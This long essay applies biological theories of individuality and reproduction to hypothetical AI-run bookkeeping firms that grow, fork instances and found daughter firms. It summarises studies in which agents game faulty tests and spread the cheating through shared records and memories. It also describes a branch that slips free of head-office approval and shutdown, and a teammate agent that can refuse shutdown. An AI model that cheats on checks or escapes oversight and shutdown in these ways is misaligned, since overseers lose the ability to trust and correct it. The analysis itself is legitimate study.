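Bottlenecks strengthen selection between collectives, but that cannot explain how they first evolved if there was little such selection without them. Ryan tested another explanation in a simulation. Each cell had two inherited traits: whether it cooperated, and how many cells it tended to found a new colony with. At the start, founding groups were large and selection did not favor cooperation. Smaller founding groups and cooperation then evolved together, and selection shifted from cells to colonies. Colonies founded by the fewest cells grew largest because their members cooperated. Selection among cells can thus produce a bottleneck that later weakens selection among cells.

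### De-Darwinizing the parts

When a whole becomes a clearer case of a reproducing unit, its parts lose some of the features that would let them evolve independently. Godfrey-Smith calls this "de-Darwinizing".

The cells in a human body still vary, divide and pass on their traits, but they all come from one fertilised egg, so they differ much less than cells from unrelated people. The germ line also restricts selection among them. A liver cell that divides faster than its neighbours may have more descendants for a while, but they all die with the body. Whether a line of cells lasts longer depends mainly on whether it ends up in the germ line, which depends on where the cells were in the embryo. Their own characteristics make little difference, so selection has little chance to improve them.

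Cancer cells escape some of these controls, but usually only until the patient dies. *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (Clarke 2013) notes an exception in the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, which pass from one animal to another and so can keep evolving. Mitochondria have lost more independence than human cells have. Most of the genes they once carried are now in the cell's nucleus, although mitochondria still divide and have some DNA of their own.

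Bottlenecks and reproductive specialisation therefore directly weaken evolution among the parts. The role of integration is less clear. Ryan suspects that division of labour mostly results from past selection among wholes, rather than making such selection possible. If so, a high integration score is better evidence about a collective's history than about whether it can evolve from now on.

Some tightly integrated things don't reproduce as units at all. A young bobtail squid collects glowing bacteria from seawater, usually about six to twelve cells, and they multiply into a colony that provides it with light. The squid and the bacteria reproduce separately. Godfrey-Smith points out that one pairing of a squid with its bacteria is not the parent of another, because the partners come together anew in each generation.

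### Metamorphosis: a bottleneck without multiplication

*Individuals* argues that, for evolutionary purposes, a butterfly is not the caterpillar's offspring, because one caterpillar can become at most one butterfly. The change could be described as reproduction because many insects lose most of their cells between larva and adult and rebuild their bodies from what is left, which looks like a bottleneck followed by a fresh start.

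Suppose 100 caterpillars, half green and half brown, go through metamorphosis, and 40 green and 10 brown ones survive. The proportion of green insects has risen from 50% to 80%, but the population has halved. If metamorphosis were the only kind of reproduction, each insect would leave either one successor or none, so the population would shrink every time selection acted. Selection of that kind soon runs out of individuals, although Daniel Dennett, the third reviewer in the 2011 exchange, thinks that lasting longer can sometimes stand in for reproducing. Butterflies avoid the problem because they lay many eggs.

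### Griesemer: must an offspring contain part of its parent?

Godfrey-Smith also discusses a stricter account by the philosopher Jim Griesemer, who defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is a piece that starts a new individual, such as a seed. Material overlap means that the offspring forms from a physical part of the parent, so it is not enough for the parent to cause a similar object to form elsewhere. The new individual must also develop, meaning that it has to change before it can reproduce. Most familiar reproduction fits this definition. A bacterium splits in two, an acorn grows on an oak, and an aspen sucker starts as part of a root.

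Retroviruses such as HIV don't fit the view that reproduction requires parents to pass material to their offspring and offspring to develop. An HIV particle carries its genes as RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. After the particle enters a cell, its RNA sequence is copied into the cell's DNA. The cell later uses that copy to make new RNA and the proteins for new virus particles. All the material in those particles comes from the cell, except perhaps for a few recycled scraps. It is also a stretch to say that a virus particle develops. Yet HIV particles have clear parents, inherit small variations from them, and evolve fast enough to cause serious medical problems.

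Dennett put a more elaborate case to Godfrey-Smith, in which a couple have their genomes sequenced. A computer program combines the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, a laboratory builds DNA to match the result, and doctors place it in a human egg. None of the DNA in the child, Hal, was ever in the couple's bodies. Godfrey-Smith accepted that Hal is their offspring, and added that whoever provided the egg is also a parent. Soon afterwards, Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a laboratory-made genome. Godfrey-Smith commented that it had a "formal parent", which supplied the sequence, and a "material parent", which supplied the cell.

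These cases are strong evidence that reproduction does not always require material overlap between parent and offspring. Griesemer could still be right about the weaker claim that life has to include some material overlap somewhere. Godfrey-Smith concedes that reproduction without overlap is rare and depends on other things that reproduce differently. HIV, for example, needs cells, which reproduce by dividing.

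### Clarke: individuals as the units on which selection can act

Clarke objects to treating features such as bottlenecks as part of what an individual is. A bottleneck reduces mosaicism but doesn't prevent it. Other arrangements can serve the same purpose by preventing competition among parts. Some organisms make mutated cells destroy themselves, and bee colonies destroy workers' eggs. In her view, biologists have mistaken various means of becoming an individual for the definition of one.

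Her own definition depends on two kinds of mechanism. A policing mechanism limits selection among the parts of an object. A demarcation mechanism maintains or increases the object's capacity to take part in selection against other objects. Sex can do this by producing offspring that differ from one another. An immune system can also do this. When two colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* meet, they may join their blood vessels, or keep their evolutionary fates separate by rejecting each other and forming a barrier of scar tissue.

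For Clarke, biological individuals are all and only the objects that have both kinds of mechanism. A human muscle cell has plenty of policing to keep its parts working together. But the body has suppressed the cell's capacity to compete with other cells in a way that matters for evolution, so a biologist studying human evolution need not count muscle cells.

Aphids show how counting the wrong units can lead to a false prediction. Suppose that in spring every insect in a clone carries version A1 of a gene. A mutation produces version A2, whose carriers have more daughters, and by the end of summer 80% of the clone carries A2. Someone who treats the whole clone as one individual will wrongly expect next year's clones to carry mostly A1. Clarke would decide what to count by asking how much selection the existing mechanisms allow within clones and between them.

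In earlier work, which Ryan describes, Clarke proposed a way to measure this. It uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises. Let *w* be a cell's number of descendants and *z* its trait, and let *W* and *Z* be the averages of these for a whole colony. Selection between colonies is cov(*W*, *Z*). Selection within colonies is the average of cov(*w*, *z*) calculated inside each one. The colonies' share of the selection is then:

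|cov(*W*, *Z*)| ÷ ( |cov(*W*, *Z*)| + |average of cov(*w*, *z*)| )

For the mixed colonies of producers and free-riders, the between-colony component is 0.1875 and the within-colony component is −0.1875, so the colonies' share is one half. When each colony grows from a single cell, nothing varies within a colony, so the share is 1. Ryan replaces the parents' traits with those of their offspring, because selection has no lasting effect on traits that offspring don't inherit.

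Clarke's account explains why bottlenecks, germ lines and boundaries all seemed important to earlier biologists. It shares Godfrey-Smith's main point, that individuality comes in degrees and can exist at several levels at once. But her formula defines a colony's fitness as the average number of descendant cells its members leave, so a colony could score well by becoming enormous without ever founding another. To tell whether it has reproduced, we still have to answer Godfrey-Smith's question of when new cells are part of the old colony and when they start a new one.

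## Four ways an AI-run firm can expand, tested against the three features

A hypothetical firm of 100 instances keeps the accounts of small businesses. Some instances enter invoices, some check the entries against bank statements and some prepare tax returns, while a lead agent hands out the work. The firm pays for its use of the model from one budget, and its instances share one memory of what they have learned, such as which client always sends receipts late.

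The firm could take on more clients in at least four ways. It could add 900 instances that share the same budget and memory. It could open regional branches, each with its own budget and memory, under a common head office. It could save a template and start a daughter firm from it. Or the whole running firm could split into two halves that operate independently.

The table scores each expansion on Godfrey-Smith's scale of 0, ½ and 1, which he devised for organisms and colonies. Applying it to firms is a new use and not a published result, and someone else could reasonably differ by half a point on several scores.

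| Expansion | Bottleneck | Reproductive specialisation | Integration | Nearest biological case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More instances, one budget and memory | 0 | 0 | 1 | An oak growing branches |
| Regional branches under a common head | ½ | ½ | ½ | An aspen sending up suckers |
| Daughter firm from one saved template | 1 | 1 | 1 | An animal growing from a fertilised egg |
| Running firm split in half | 0 | 0 | ½ | A coral breaking in two |

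### More instances under one budget

The firm keeps working while the 900 new instances start. It keeps its clients, money and memory, and never has to rebuild from something small, so it scores 0 for bottleneck. No instance founds a firm, so it also scores 0 for reproductive specialisation.

Integration can be high, judging by current products. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes sessions in which one agent hands work to others. The agents share files, login credentials and a workspace, but each has its own conversation history. When a session reaches its spending cap, its background workflows pause. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams whose agents take jobs from a shared list, and no agent can take a job until the jobs it depends on are finished. In the bookkeeping firm, an instance that checks bank statements would have to wait for the one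 that enters invoices. An instance without money, credentials or records can do almost nothing.

That is why the score is 1, but it depends on how the firm divides its work. If each instance handled its own clients from start to finish, most instances could disappear without affecting the rest, and ½ would be fairer.

A firm of 1,000 instances would probably need many sessions, since each session can have at most 25 helpers at a time, not counting those in background workflows. The sessions can share memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents can use at once without overwriting one another's work. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process called "dreaming", which looks through past sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes and revises the memory. What one instance learns about a client's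 receipts could then reach the other 999.

### Regional branches with a common head

Suppose the head office opens a northern branch by moving five working instances into it, along with their conversation histories and the region's clients, and the branch later grows to 60 instances. Five is far fewer than 60 but more than one, so the bottleneck is partial, as it is for an aspen sucker. If the head office had started the branch from a single saved template, the bottleneck score would be 1 even though the branch would still take orders, because the score measures how narrowly the branch starts, not how independent it becomes.

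In this example, only the head office can open branches. The score is ½ because founding is restricted to one part of the firm, but the branches have no head office of their own and so cannot open further branches. An aspen sucker, by contrast, can send up suckers of its own.

If the head office let branches open other branches, the score for reproductive specialisation would fall to 0, because any part of the firm could then open a new branch. But the branches would become better candidates for reproducing units, because there would be lines of descent among them. Since a lower score on one feature can accompany a stronger case for reproduction, there is good reason not to add up the scores.

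The instances in a branch depend on one another as before, but the branches depend on one another only through the head office. Existing memory tools allow this arrangement, since a company can have one store that every agent can read but not change, and separate stores that particular agents can also write to. An error in the northern branch's own memory would then stay in that branch.

### A daughter firm from one saved template

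To start a daughter firm, the parent saves a template and launches one instance from it, which then launches the others. However large the daughter grows, everything in it traces back to that template, so it scores 1 for bottleneck.

The width of a bottleneck depends on how many separate sources contribute to the new whole. A human egg is a bottleneck because it is one cell, whatever the size of its genome. In the same way, a single template is a narrow bottleneck even if it is an enormous file.

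The daughter firm lacks whatever the template leaves out, including half-finished tax returns and anything the parent's instances worked out without recording it. It also inherits any mistake in the template. If the instructions wrongly treat refunds as income, every instance in the daughter will make that error from the first day, just as a mutation in one of Dawkins's single-celled spores is passed to every cell that grows from it.

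The score of 1 for reproductive specialisation is based on the assumption that one agent in the parent has permission to found firms, and that the template gives the daughter such an agent too, so the daughter can have daughters of its own. The score of 1 for integration describes how closely the instances *inside* each firm depend on one another. Close ties between the parent and the daughter would suggest growth rather than reproduction, because they would make the pair look more like a single firm.

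### Splitting the running firm

Splitting the firm leaves no obvious parent, because each half has an equal claim to be the original. Godfrey-Smith still counts such fission as reproduction for evolutionary purposes, though he notes that John Maynard Smith preferred to call what evolution requires "multiplication" and Stephen Jay Gould preferred "plurification". There are now two bookkeeping firms instead of one, even though splitting scores 0 for bottleneck.

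Each half can have a full copy of the shared memory, because it consists of files that developers can export. The two halves have to divide the money and the clients. A bacterium similarly copies its DNA and divides the rest of its contents between two cells.

Without a bottleneck, the two firms may differ very little. Suppose the 100 instances vary in how readily they query a doubtful receipt, because of what each has come across in its work. If the instances are split in half at random, on average only about 1% of that variation will be between the two firms rather than within them. Selection between the firms would have little variation to act on at first, unless the split followed an existing difference, such as the region each instance served.

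Integration scores ½ because if the firm survives being cut in half, its parts cannot have depended on one another completely. If all the tax instances ended up in one half, the other would have to start new ones, but could do so quickly. Godfrey-Smith mentions corals and sea anemones that multiply by breaking apart, and some seem to have evolved to do so. They are closer to this firm than a buffalo herd that splits, because a herd has hardly any division of labour.

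### A bottleneck for the instance, or for the firm

Most new instances have a narrow start. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its programming tool Claude Code, a helper agent begins with its own instructions, a message describing the task, the project's standing instructions and a few other items. It does not receive the conversation that led to its launch or the files the launching agent has already read.

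When the bookkeeping firm adds 900 instances, each instance goes through a bottleneck, but the firm does not. When a daughter firm grows to 100 instances, each instance goes through a bottleneck, and so does the firm as a whole. Anyone who counts bottlenecks without separating instances from firms will count 900 in the first case and 101 in the second, and conclude that the first firm has reproduced about nine times as much, although only the second is a new firm.

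A firm can also copy units of intermediate size, such as teams. *What fully automated firms will look like* suggests copying successful teams, such as the early staff of SpaceX, to work on a thousand projects at once. If a firm saved one such team as a template and started a thousand copies under a single budget, each team would pass through a bottleneck but the firm would not.

Even a new instance does not always pass through a bottleneck. Claude Code can also create a "fork", a helper that starts with the whole existing conversation, including any misunderstandings in it. A bookkeeping firm could double its number of instances by forking every one it is running, without a bottleneck for either the instances or the firm.

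Unlike an oak, an AI-run firm can change every part of itself without founding a new firm, because new instances start from the current standard instructions. If the lead agent corrects the refund rule in those instructions, instances that are already running keep the old rule and new ones start with the correction. If no instance runs for more than a day, the whole firm will follow the new rule within a day. A mutation in one twig of an oak can never spread to the existing branches. A firm-level bottleneck is therefore less important for evolving complex designs than a bottleneck is in plants and animals, though it is still useful for telling which firm came from which.

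### Who can launch instances and who can found firms

Reproductive specialisation in a firm of instances depends mostly on permissions, whereas in an animal it depends on what different cells can do. In Anthropic's agent teams, only the lead can create teammates, and it stays the lead until its session ends. Claude Code's ordinary helpers can launch their own helpers, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. A user can change that limit, or stop a particular helper from launching others by withholding the required tool.

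These permissions control who can add *parts* to the firm. Similarly, a small number of stem cells in bone marrow specialise in supplying the body's blood cells, but they do not produce new people. A lead agent that launches every bookkeeping instance is likewise not the firm's germ line unless it can also start another firm.

To found a daughter firm, at least one agent also needs access to a complete template, money for the new firm to spend, and authority to open accounts and sign contracts in the new firm's name. People have kept most of these powers in the businesses that exist so far, including Luna's shop. If a person starts a daughter firm from a saved template, no part of the parent founds it, and the score of 1 for reproductive specialisation no longer applies. This case is more like a grower taking a cutting from an apple tree.

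Permissions are also easier to reverse than the differences between cells. A bookkeeping instance that runs on the same weights as the lead could take over launching instances as soon as someone changed a setting. Honey bee workers, which police one another's eggs, are a better comparison than cells, because the restriction on both bees and instances lasts only while something enforces it.

### The objection that a data centre does the copying

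The three features may not apply to these firms at all. In *Individuals*, collective reproducers are ultimately made of simple ones, and the three features "don't seem to help" with other kinds of reproduction. An instance has no copying machinery of its own. Software in a data centre loads the weights and opens the session, so an instance is more like a virus or a gene than a cell. A firm of instances would then be made of scaffolded parts, and scoring it on the three features would be a mistake.

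One reply is that the copying machinery need not belong to the instance if it belongs to the firm. A gene can't copy itself either, but the cell that copies it is part of the same body. The lead agent decides when to launch a tax instance and writes its instructions, and the firm pays for it, so the copying is at least partly internal to the firm.

The rest of the machinery is harder to count as the firm's own. The provider owns the software and usually the weights and the chips. It serves the firm's rivals with the same equipment and sets limits that the firm cannot lift, such as the cap on helpers in a session. It can also change the machinery without being asked. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents this as an advantage, because the software around the model can change along with the model and customers don't have to maintain it. A firm that ran freely available weights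 on its own computers would have a better claim to be copying its instances itself. It would still have to buy electricity, but bacteria also need outside supplies to reproduce.

Queller, in his exchange with Godfrey-Smith, imagined an organism that takes working parts from its prey's cells, such as the structures that build proteins, and uses them for its own reproduction. He thought it would be able to evolve as well as any other organism, except that the captured parts would go on evolving in ways that suited the prey. Similarly, when bookkeeping firms rent their models, competition among the firms can favour better instructions and records, or a better choice of provider, but the model itself will mainly change to suit the provider's business.

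The objection is even weaker if the definition of individuality does not mention copying machinery. Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, defines an individual by its capacity to undergo selection at its own level. She wants a measure that works for very different kinds of whole, and points out that insect colonies did not evolve through cells sticking together. By her definition, an AI-run firm could be an individual even if outsiders did all the copying. This supports treating firms as individuals, but it does not justify the scores, because Clarke does not rely on the three features.

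What each feature does partly justifies the scores. The daughter firm's bottleneck makes its descent clear and gives early changes a wide effect, whoever owns the data centre. Bottlenecks and germ lines also restrain competition among an animal's parts, but if bookkeeping instances start only when the lead agent launches them, there may be little such competition to restrain. In that case, a score of 1 is good evidence about the daughter's descent, but it is much weaker evidence that the whole has brought its parts under control than the same score would be for an animal.

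Outside machinery may also become internal. Bourrat's *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties* discusses a model in which a structure in the environment first gives groups the properties that selection requires. The groups later take over those properties themselves, which is the step called "endogenization". An AI-run firm might follow a similar path if a person started its first few daughters and an agent inside the firm later gained the money and permission to start more.

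### A branch that slowly stops reporting

Suppose the northern branch at first sends the head office its accounts every day and asks it to approve any purchase over £500. After three months it reports once a week, and after six it no longer asks for approval. By the ninth month it pays for the model out of its own fees, through an account that the head office cannot close. At the end of the year the head office shuts down and the branch carries on.

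No event in that year looks like a birth. The branch's partial bottleneck occurred when it opened and five instances moved north, and no later event changes its width. The branch's integration rises as its own instances take over jobs that the head office used to do. Its score for reproductive specialisation depends on whether it gains the power to open other offices, and on who in the branch can use that power. A strawberry plant whose runner breaks late has a similar history.

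Whether a branch still sends reports to the head office is a poor test of its independence. Godfrey-Smith is wary of using physical separation to identify offspring, because ramets can stay attached while exchanging very little. A branch could likewise keep sending reports that nobody reads. Another branch might send none and still have to close if the head office stopped funding it.

It is more informative to ask whether the branch could keep going without the head office, and whether the head office could still shut it down. In this example, both answers had changed by the ninth month, when the branch met the definition of a daughter firm. The branch therefore needs two dates, one for when it started and one for when it became independent. If it had opened with 50 of the firm's 100 instances instead of five, the same slow separation would have been a gradual version of the split.

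Agents in Anthropic's current teams cannot separate gradually like this. A teammate can refuse the lead's request to shut down, but if it runs inside the lead's process, its background work cannot outlast that process. A branch would need its own sessions, credentials and source of money to separate gradually.

### A daughter firm that keeps receiving updates

In another case, the daughter firm has its own clients and bank account but receives the parent's latest instructions and memory every Monday. It started from a single template and can go bankrupt while the parent survives, which are good reasons to count it as an offspring. The weekly updates have no close equivalent in animals, since a mother may feed her young for months after birth but does not keep replacing their genes.

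The effect of these updates depends on whether the daughter can refuse them. If it cannot, and each update completely replaces its instructions and memory, a better way of handling refunds that it discovers on Tuesday will be gone by the following Monday. The two firms can still succeed or fail separately, but selection also needs lasting differences between them, and those cannot build up. A daughter like this is closer to a branch than its separate bank account suggests, because it does not fully make its own decisions.

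Existing software allows both arrangements. In Anthropic's managed service, an agent that calls other agents keeps using the versions that were current when someone last set up or updated its list of those agents. In Claude Code, an edit to a helper's saved definition usually takes effect the next time an agent calls that helper. A daughter firm built the first way could examine the parent's changes and choose which to adopt, while one that read its definitions directly from the parent's files would change whenever the parent did.

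A daughter could also read the parent's memory while recording its own discoveries in a separate store. The parent's updates would add to the daughter's knowledge without erasing what it had learned itself, and the two firms could gradually diverge. If the parent could read that separate store as well, each firm would learn from the other. They would still have separate money and clients, but it would become harder to tell which firm a new practice had come from.

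## Could the instances themselves be the reproducing individuals?

A bookkeeping firm that adds 900 instances under one budget has grown without producing another firm. Its instances might still be reproducing, as a tree's cells do while the tree grows. To pass the test that Godfrey-Smith applied to strawberry ramets, the instances would have to vary, differ in how many new instances they make, and pass on their distinctive traits.

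AI instances are most likely to fail the inheritance requirement. One instance may launch many more instances than another, but this has no lasting effect on what the firm's instances are like unless the new ones take after the ones that launched them.

### Evidence that ramets evolve

Selection among ramets can occur without seeds. If a clone's traits help it make ramets faster than its neighbours do, its ramets will occupy a growing share of the ground. Biologists call this genotypic selection.

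In *Effects of four generations of density-dependent selection on life history traits*, van Kleunen and Fischer show how quickly selection among ramets, the plantlets a clonal plant produces, can work. They collected 40 genetically different plants of *Ranunculus reptans*, a small buttercup that spreads by runners on the shores of Lake Constance, and grew mixtures of them in 32 trays. Half the trays started with 40 ramets and half with 200. After some months they dug up the rooted ramets in each tray, picked 40 or 200 at random, and planted the next tray with those. Plants that had made more rooted ramets therefore had a better chance of appearing in the next round.

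After four rounds, in which no plant came from a seed, the researchers grew plants from the surviving lines in both crowded and uncrowded trays. Plants with crowded ancestors had 34% fewer branches per ramet than plants with uncrowded ancestors when grown in crowded trays, and 37% more when grown in uncrowded trays. Branching less in a crowd may help runners grow clear of neighbours. The share of ramets that flowered had not changed. Each treatment had 16 separate lines, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in branching.

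If making ramets is only growth, no plant in this experiment reproduced, yet the plants in the trays changed heritably. However, the trays started with 40 genets, so the change may have come from some genets becoming more common. Van Kleunen, Fischer and Schmid ran a companion experiment that did use seeds. In *Three generations under low versus high neighborhood density affect the life history*, they point out that selection without seeds can act only on the original genotypes, new mutations, or perhaps heritable changes in how genes are used. Four rounds leave little time for useful mutations to arise and spread, so a shift among the original genotypes is the most likely explanation. The experiment without seeds is good evidence for selection between clones, but it does not show that ramets of the same clone evolve.

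For the instances to be the reproducing individuals, there must be inherited differences within a clone. Yu (2022), in *Multi-level genetic variation and somatic genetic drift in the model seagrass species*, looked for such differences in eelgrass, a flowering plant that forms seabed meadows. Divers collected 24 ramets, the individual shoots of a clonal plant, from a six-hectare meadow in Finland, and sequencing showed that all of them came from one seed. Even so, some ramets carried mutations throughout their tissue that others lacked. There were 7,054 of these mutations, of which 432 altered a protein, and two ramets differed by 1,216 on average.

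*A somatic genetic clock for clonal species* (2024) explains how a mutation can spread from one cell to a whole ramet. Yu, Renton and colleagues estimate that the outer layer of an eelgrass shoot's growing tip has 7 to 12 stem cells, and that only three or four of them give rise to a new shoot. If one of those carries a mutation, a larger share of cells will carry it in the new shoot than in the old one. If none does, the new shoot lacks it. After repeated branching, chance alone can leave a mutation in every cell of one ramet and in no cell of another. The first ramet then passes it on to all the ramets it produces.

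Variation and inheritance within a clone are therefore well established, but there is less evidence for selection. Yu found weak signs that selection among ramets had removed harmful mutations, and stronger signs that selection among the cells inside each ramet had done so. Yu had not yet tested whether any mutation helped a ramet spread.

Old aspens show that ramets can also pass on damage. In *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree*, Ally, Ritland and Otto (2010) studied 719 ramets from 20 male clones in British Columbia. They estimated each clone's age from the mutations that separated its ramets, then measured how much viable pollen it made. Older clones made less. The average loss was 8%, but the oldest clone had lost more than three quarters of its fertility.

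An aspen does not need pollen to send up suckers, so a mutation that harms only pollen can pass from ramet to ramet for thousands of years. Ally and her colleagues also considered whether such mutations had spread because they helped the clones grow. They found no link between a ramet's growth rate and its fertility, though they could not rule this explanation out. The decline in fertility is therefore evidence that ramets inherit mutations, but not that selection among ramets caused the decline.

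### Launching from a template and forking

Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs 100 instances. Half have become careful because of receipts they have seen, and they check every doubtful receipt with the client. The other half are hasty and guess. Each careful instance launches three new instances and each hasty one launches one, making 200 new instances in all.

If every new instance starts from the firm's master template, it lacks the experience that made its launcher careful or hasty. It will become careful or hasty through its own work, so about half of the new instances will be careful, as before. If each new instance is instead a fork, it starts with its launcher's conversation and memory. In that case, 150 of the 200 new instances, or 75%, will be careful if the habit carries over perfectly.

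The breeders' formula, R = h²S, gives the same result. Careful instances make up 50% of the original group, but 75% when each instance is counted once for every instance it launched, so S is 0.25 under both methods. With perfect forks h² is 1, so the careful share rises by 25 percentage points, whereas with a template h² is 0, so the share stays the same however many more instances the careful ones launch.

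The two methods also produce different family trees. In template launches, every instance gets its starting state from the template, so the tree has a single generation of instances, all descended directly from the template. A tree showing which instance launched which might have many generations, but it would not help anyone predict which instances are careful.

Forks produce a tree with real branches. Suppose an instance learns on Monday that a client's invoices are in euros, and forks into two on Tuesday. On Wednesday one of the two learns that the client also pays late, then forks again. Its forks know both facts, while forks of the other know only about the euros. One could work out the order of branching by comparing what the instances know, as one can by comparing mutations in eelgrass.

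For selection to occur, some instances must still be forked more often than others because of their habits. If the firm forks whichever instance happens to be free, some habits will become more common by luck rather than by selection. If the lead agent forks the instances that finish their work fastest, habits that save time will spread, including bad ones such as guessing. This is selection even though the lead agent makes the choice, just as apple varieties become more common when growers choose to take cuttings from them.

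The aspens suggest a risk for firms that fork for a long time. If a line of forks only enters invoices, its memory of how to prepare tax returns could become outdated or garbled without affecting how often the firm forks it, and nobody would notice until someone asked for a tax return. A saved template can go out of date, but it does not degrade in this way.

### How much of its behaviour an instance can pass on

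Real forks will not always pass on habits perfectly. A model can process only a limited amount of text, so the earliest parts of the conversation may drop out as a line of forks continues. Two experiments from November 2026 give some idea of how much an instance's history affects what it does next, although neither tested forks directly.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, simulated a society of 50 agents running on the same model. Each agent had a written personality and its own memory, and could talk to the others on three social platforms. Giving an agent another agent's memory moved its results on a set of personality tests about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, slightly further than swapping their written personalities did. When the researchers swapped both the memories and the conversations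 of two agents and restarted the simulation, each agent behaved like the one whose history it had received, starting with its next turn.

A fork would keep the written personality as well, so it should resemble its parent even more closely. But all 20 pairs in the memory tests included the same strongly authoritarian agent, whose memories may have had an unusually large effect.

The other experiment concerns a single habit, writing code just to get past a test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents from cheating in this way. Some agents could see a teammate's cheat, which an automatic checker had accepted, while they worked on their first problem. They then moved on to a new problem, where they couldn't see any teammate's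 work.

When the second problem followed in the same conversation, 70% of these agents cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammate's work on the first problem. In a separate experiment, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, and the figures were 39% and 32%. A fork starts with the whole conversation, so it should behave like the agent that continued. An instance that starts from a template with a handover note is more like the fresh agent, which picked up little of the habit of cheating in this experiment.

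Notes can have a larger effect in other circumstances. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models with and without stored memories. Some memories were notes that agents had made while legitimately repairing out-of-date tests. Agents given these notes later weakened correct tests and cheated more on the collection of faulty problems that Vaid also used. So a template launch can pass on habits after all if the launching instance adds its own notes, even if neither instance knows that the notes have this effect.

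### Central updates and merged memories

Even a firm that forks all its instances can break the link between parent and offspring, in two ways that plants cannot.

A central update can erase the inherited differences between instances. Suppose that on Friday the bookkeeping firm ends every conversation and replaces every instance's memory with the same new master copy. On Saturday, an instance forked from a careful line is no more careful than one forked from a hasty line. The record of which instance forked from which is still accurate, but it no longer predicts how the instances behave.

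An update breaks inheritance only for the parts it replaces. If the firm moves to a new model but keeps each instance's memory, the instances can still inherit different knowledge, although the new model may act on it differently.

The effect also depends on where the master copy comes from. If someone writes it from scratch, no existing instance is its parent. If it is copied from the memory of the firm's most successful instance, that instance becomes the parent of the whole next generation, and every other line ends. This is very strong selection, like replanting an entire orchard with cuttings from one tree. But it leaves all the instances alike, so no further selection can happen among them until different experiences make them differ again.

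The other way to break the link is to merge what separate instances have learned, as Patel's "mega-Sundar" does by absorbing the lessons of its specialised copies. A child inherits about half its genes from each of two parents, so it resembles them more than it resembles strangers. If 1,000 instances contribute to one shared memory and every new instance starts from it, all the new instances have the same 1,000 sources. No new instance resembles a particular source more closely than the other new instances do, so selection has no parent–offspring resemblance to act on.

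Merging on a smaller scale can also remove variation. Suppose instances differ in how large an error they will ignore, and each new instance takes the average of two others chosen at random. The variance, a standard measure of how much instances differ, then halves each generation, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten generations. Sexual reproduction does not remove variation this way, because parents pass on genes whole, and those genes can separate again later.

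A shared memory can also keep each lesson intact. If one instance learns that a client pays late and another learns that a supplier overcharges, the merged memory can include both facts. The firm loses nothing and may learn much faster than if each line of forks had to learn everything for itself. But its instances no longer differ in what they know, and their own evolution requires such differences. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, merging de-Darwinizes the instances, though it does this by erasing their differences, whereas a germ line does it by preventing most cells from founding new organisms.

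If each team of ten instances merges its lessons only within the team, differences between teams can persist. Suppose the firm then copies whole teams, with their memories, and copies the successful ones more often. The teams would pass the strawberry test even though the instances inside them would not.

### Cheating that spreads between instances

A habit can also become common among instances without any of them inheriting it. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's accepted cheat in the team's shared record. When an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. These figures are for one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

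Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Every network included one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

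These agents ran on the same weights and had the same rule against cheating, so identical copies can come to behave differently. But the cheaters did not have more offspring than the honest agents. The number of places in each network stayed at 256, and cheating spread because agents learned it from their neighbours.

Suppose one instance in a team of ten cheats. If three teammates imitate it, four of the ten instances cheat. If it instead forks three times, four of thirteen cheat. There are four cheaters in both cases, but the original cheater has offspring only in the second, and selection requires offspring.

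Godfrey-Smith's doubts about prions apply here too, because a cheating agent changes the behaviour of an agent that is already running. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents passed on a method, not a copy of a program. One could still say that the method reproduces, with the agents as its hosts, but then the individuals to count would be methods, and one agent still wouldn't be the parent of another.

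The habit also didn't last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Cheating may last longer where agents draw on a permanent store of past work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes fraudulent mathematical proofs that spread through a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques.

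Instances that learn from their neighbours can appear to inherit habits when they don't. A new instance that joins its launcher's team sees the same record, so both may cheat even if the new one started from a clean template. Biologists have a similar problem with birds, because chicks share a nest as well as genes with their parents, so they move eggs to other nests. The bookkeeping firm could place each new fork in a different team from its parent. If forks of careful instances were still more careful than their new teammates, they would probably have inherited the habit. If they soon behaved like everyone else in the new team, the firm's instances would fail the strawberry test, however often they forked.

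## Counting offspring and fitness: instances or firms

Counting instances is one way to judge how well a firm has done, even if the instances pass on none of their habits. A firm that grows from 100 instances to 1,000 has clearly succeeded in some way, and so has a firm that stays small and founds three others. Which did better depends on whether we count instances, which favours the first firm, or firms, which favours the second.

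### Two measures of a group's fitness

Biologists face this problem wherever living things form groups, such as cells in a body or bees in a colony. In 1988 the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two ways of studying selection in such populations, and the philosopher Samir Okasha built on their distinction in 2006. Michod, in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, explains that a biologist may focus on the members and treat the group as part of their surroundings, or focus on the groups themselves as things that survive and reproduce.

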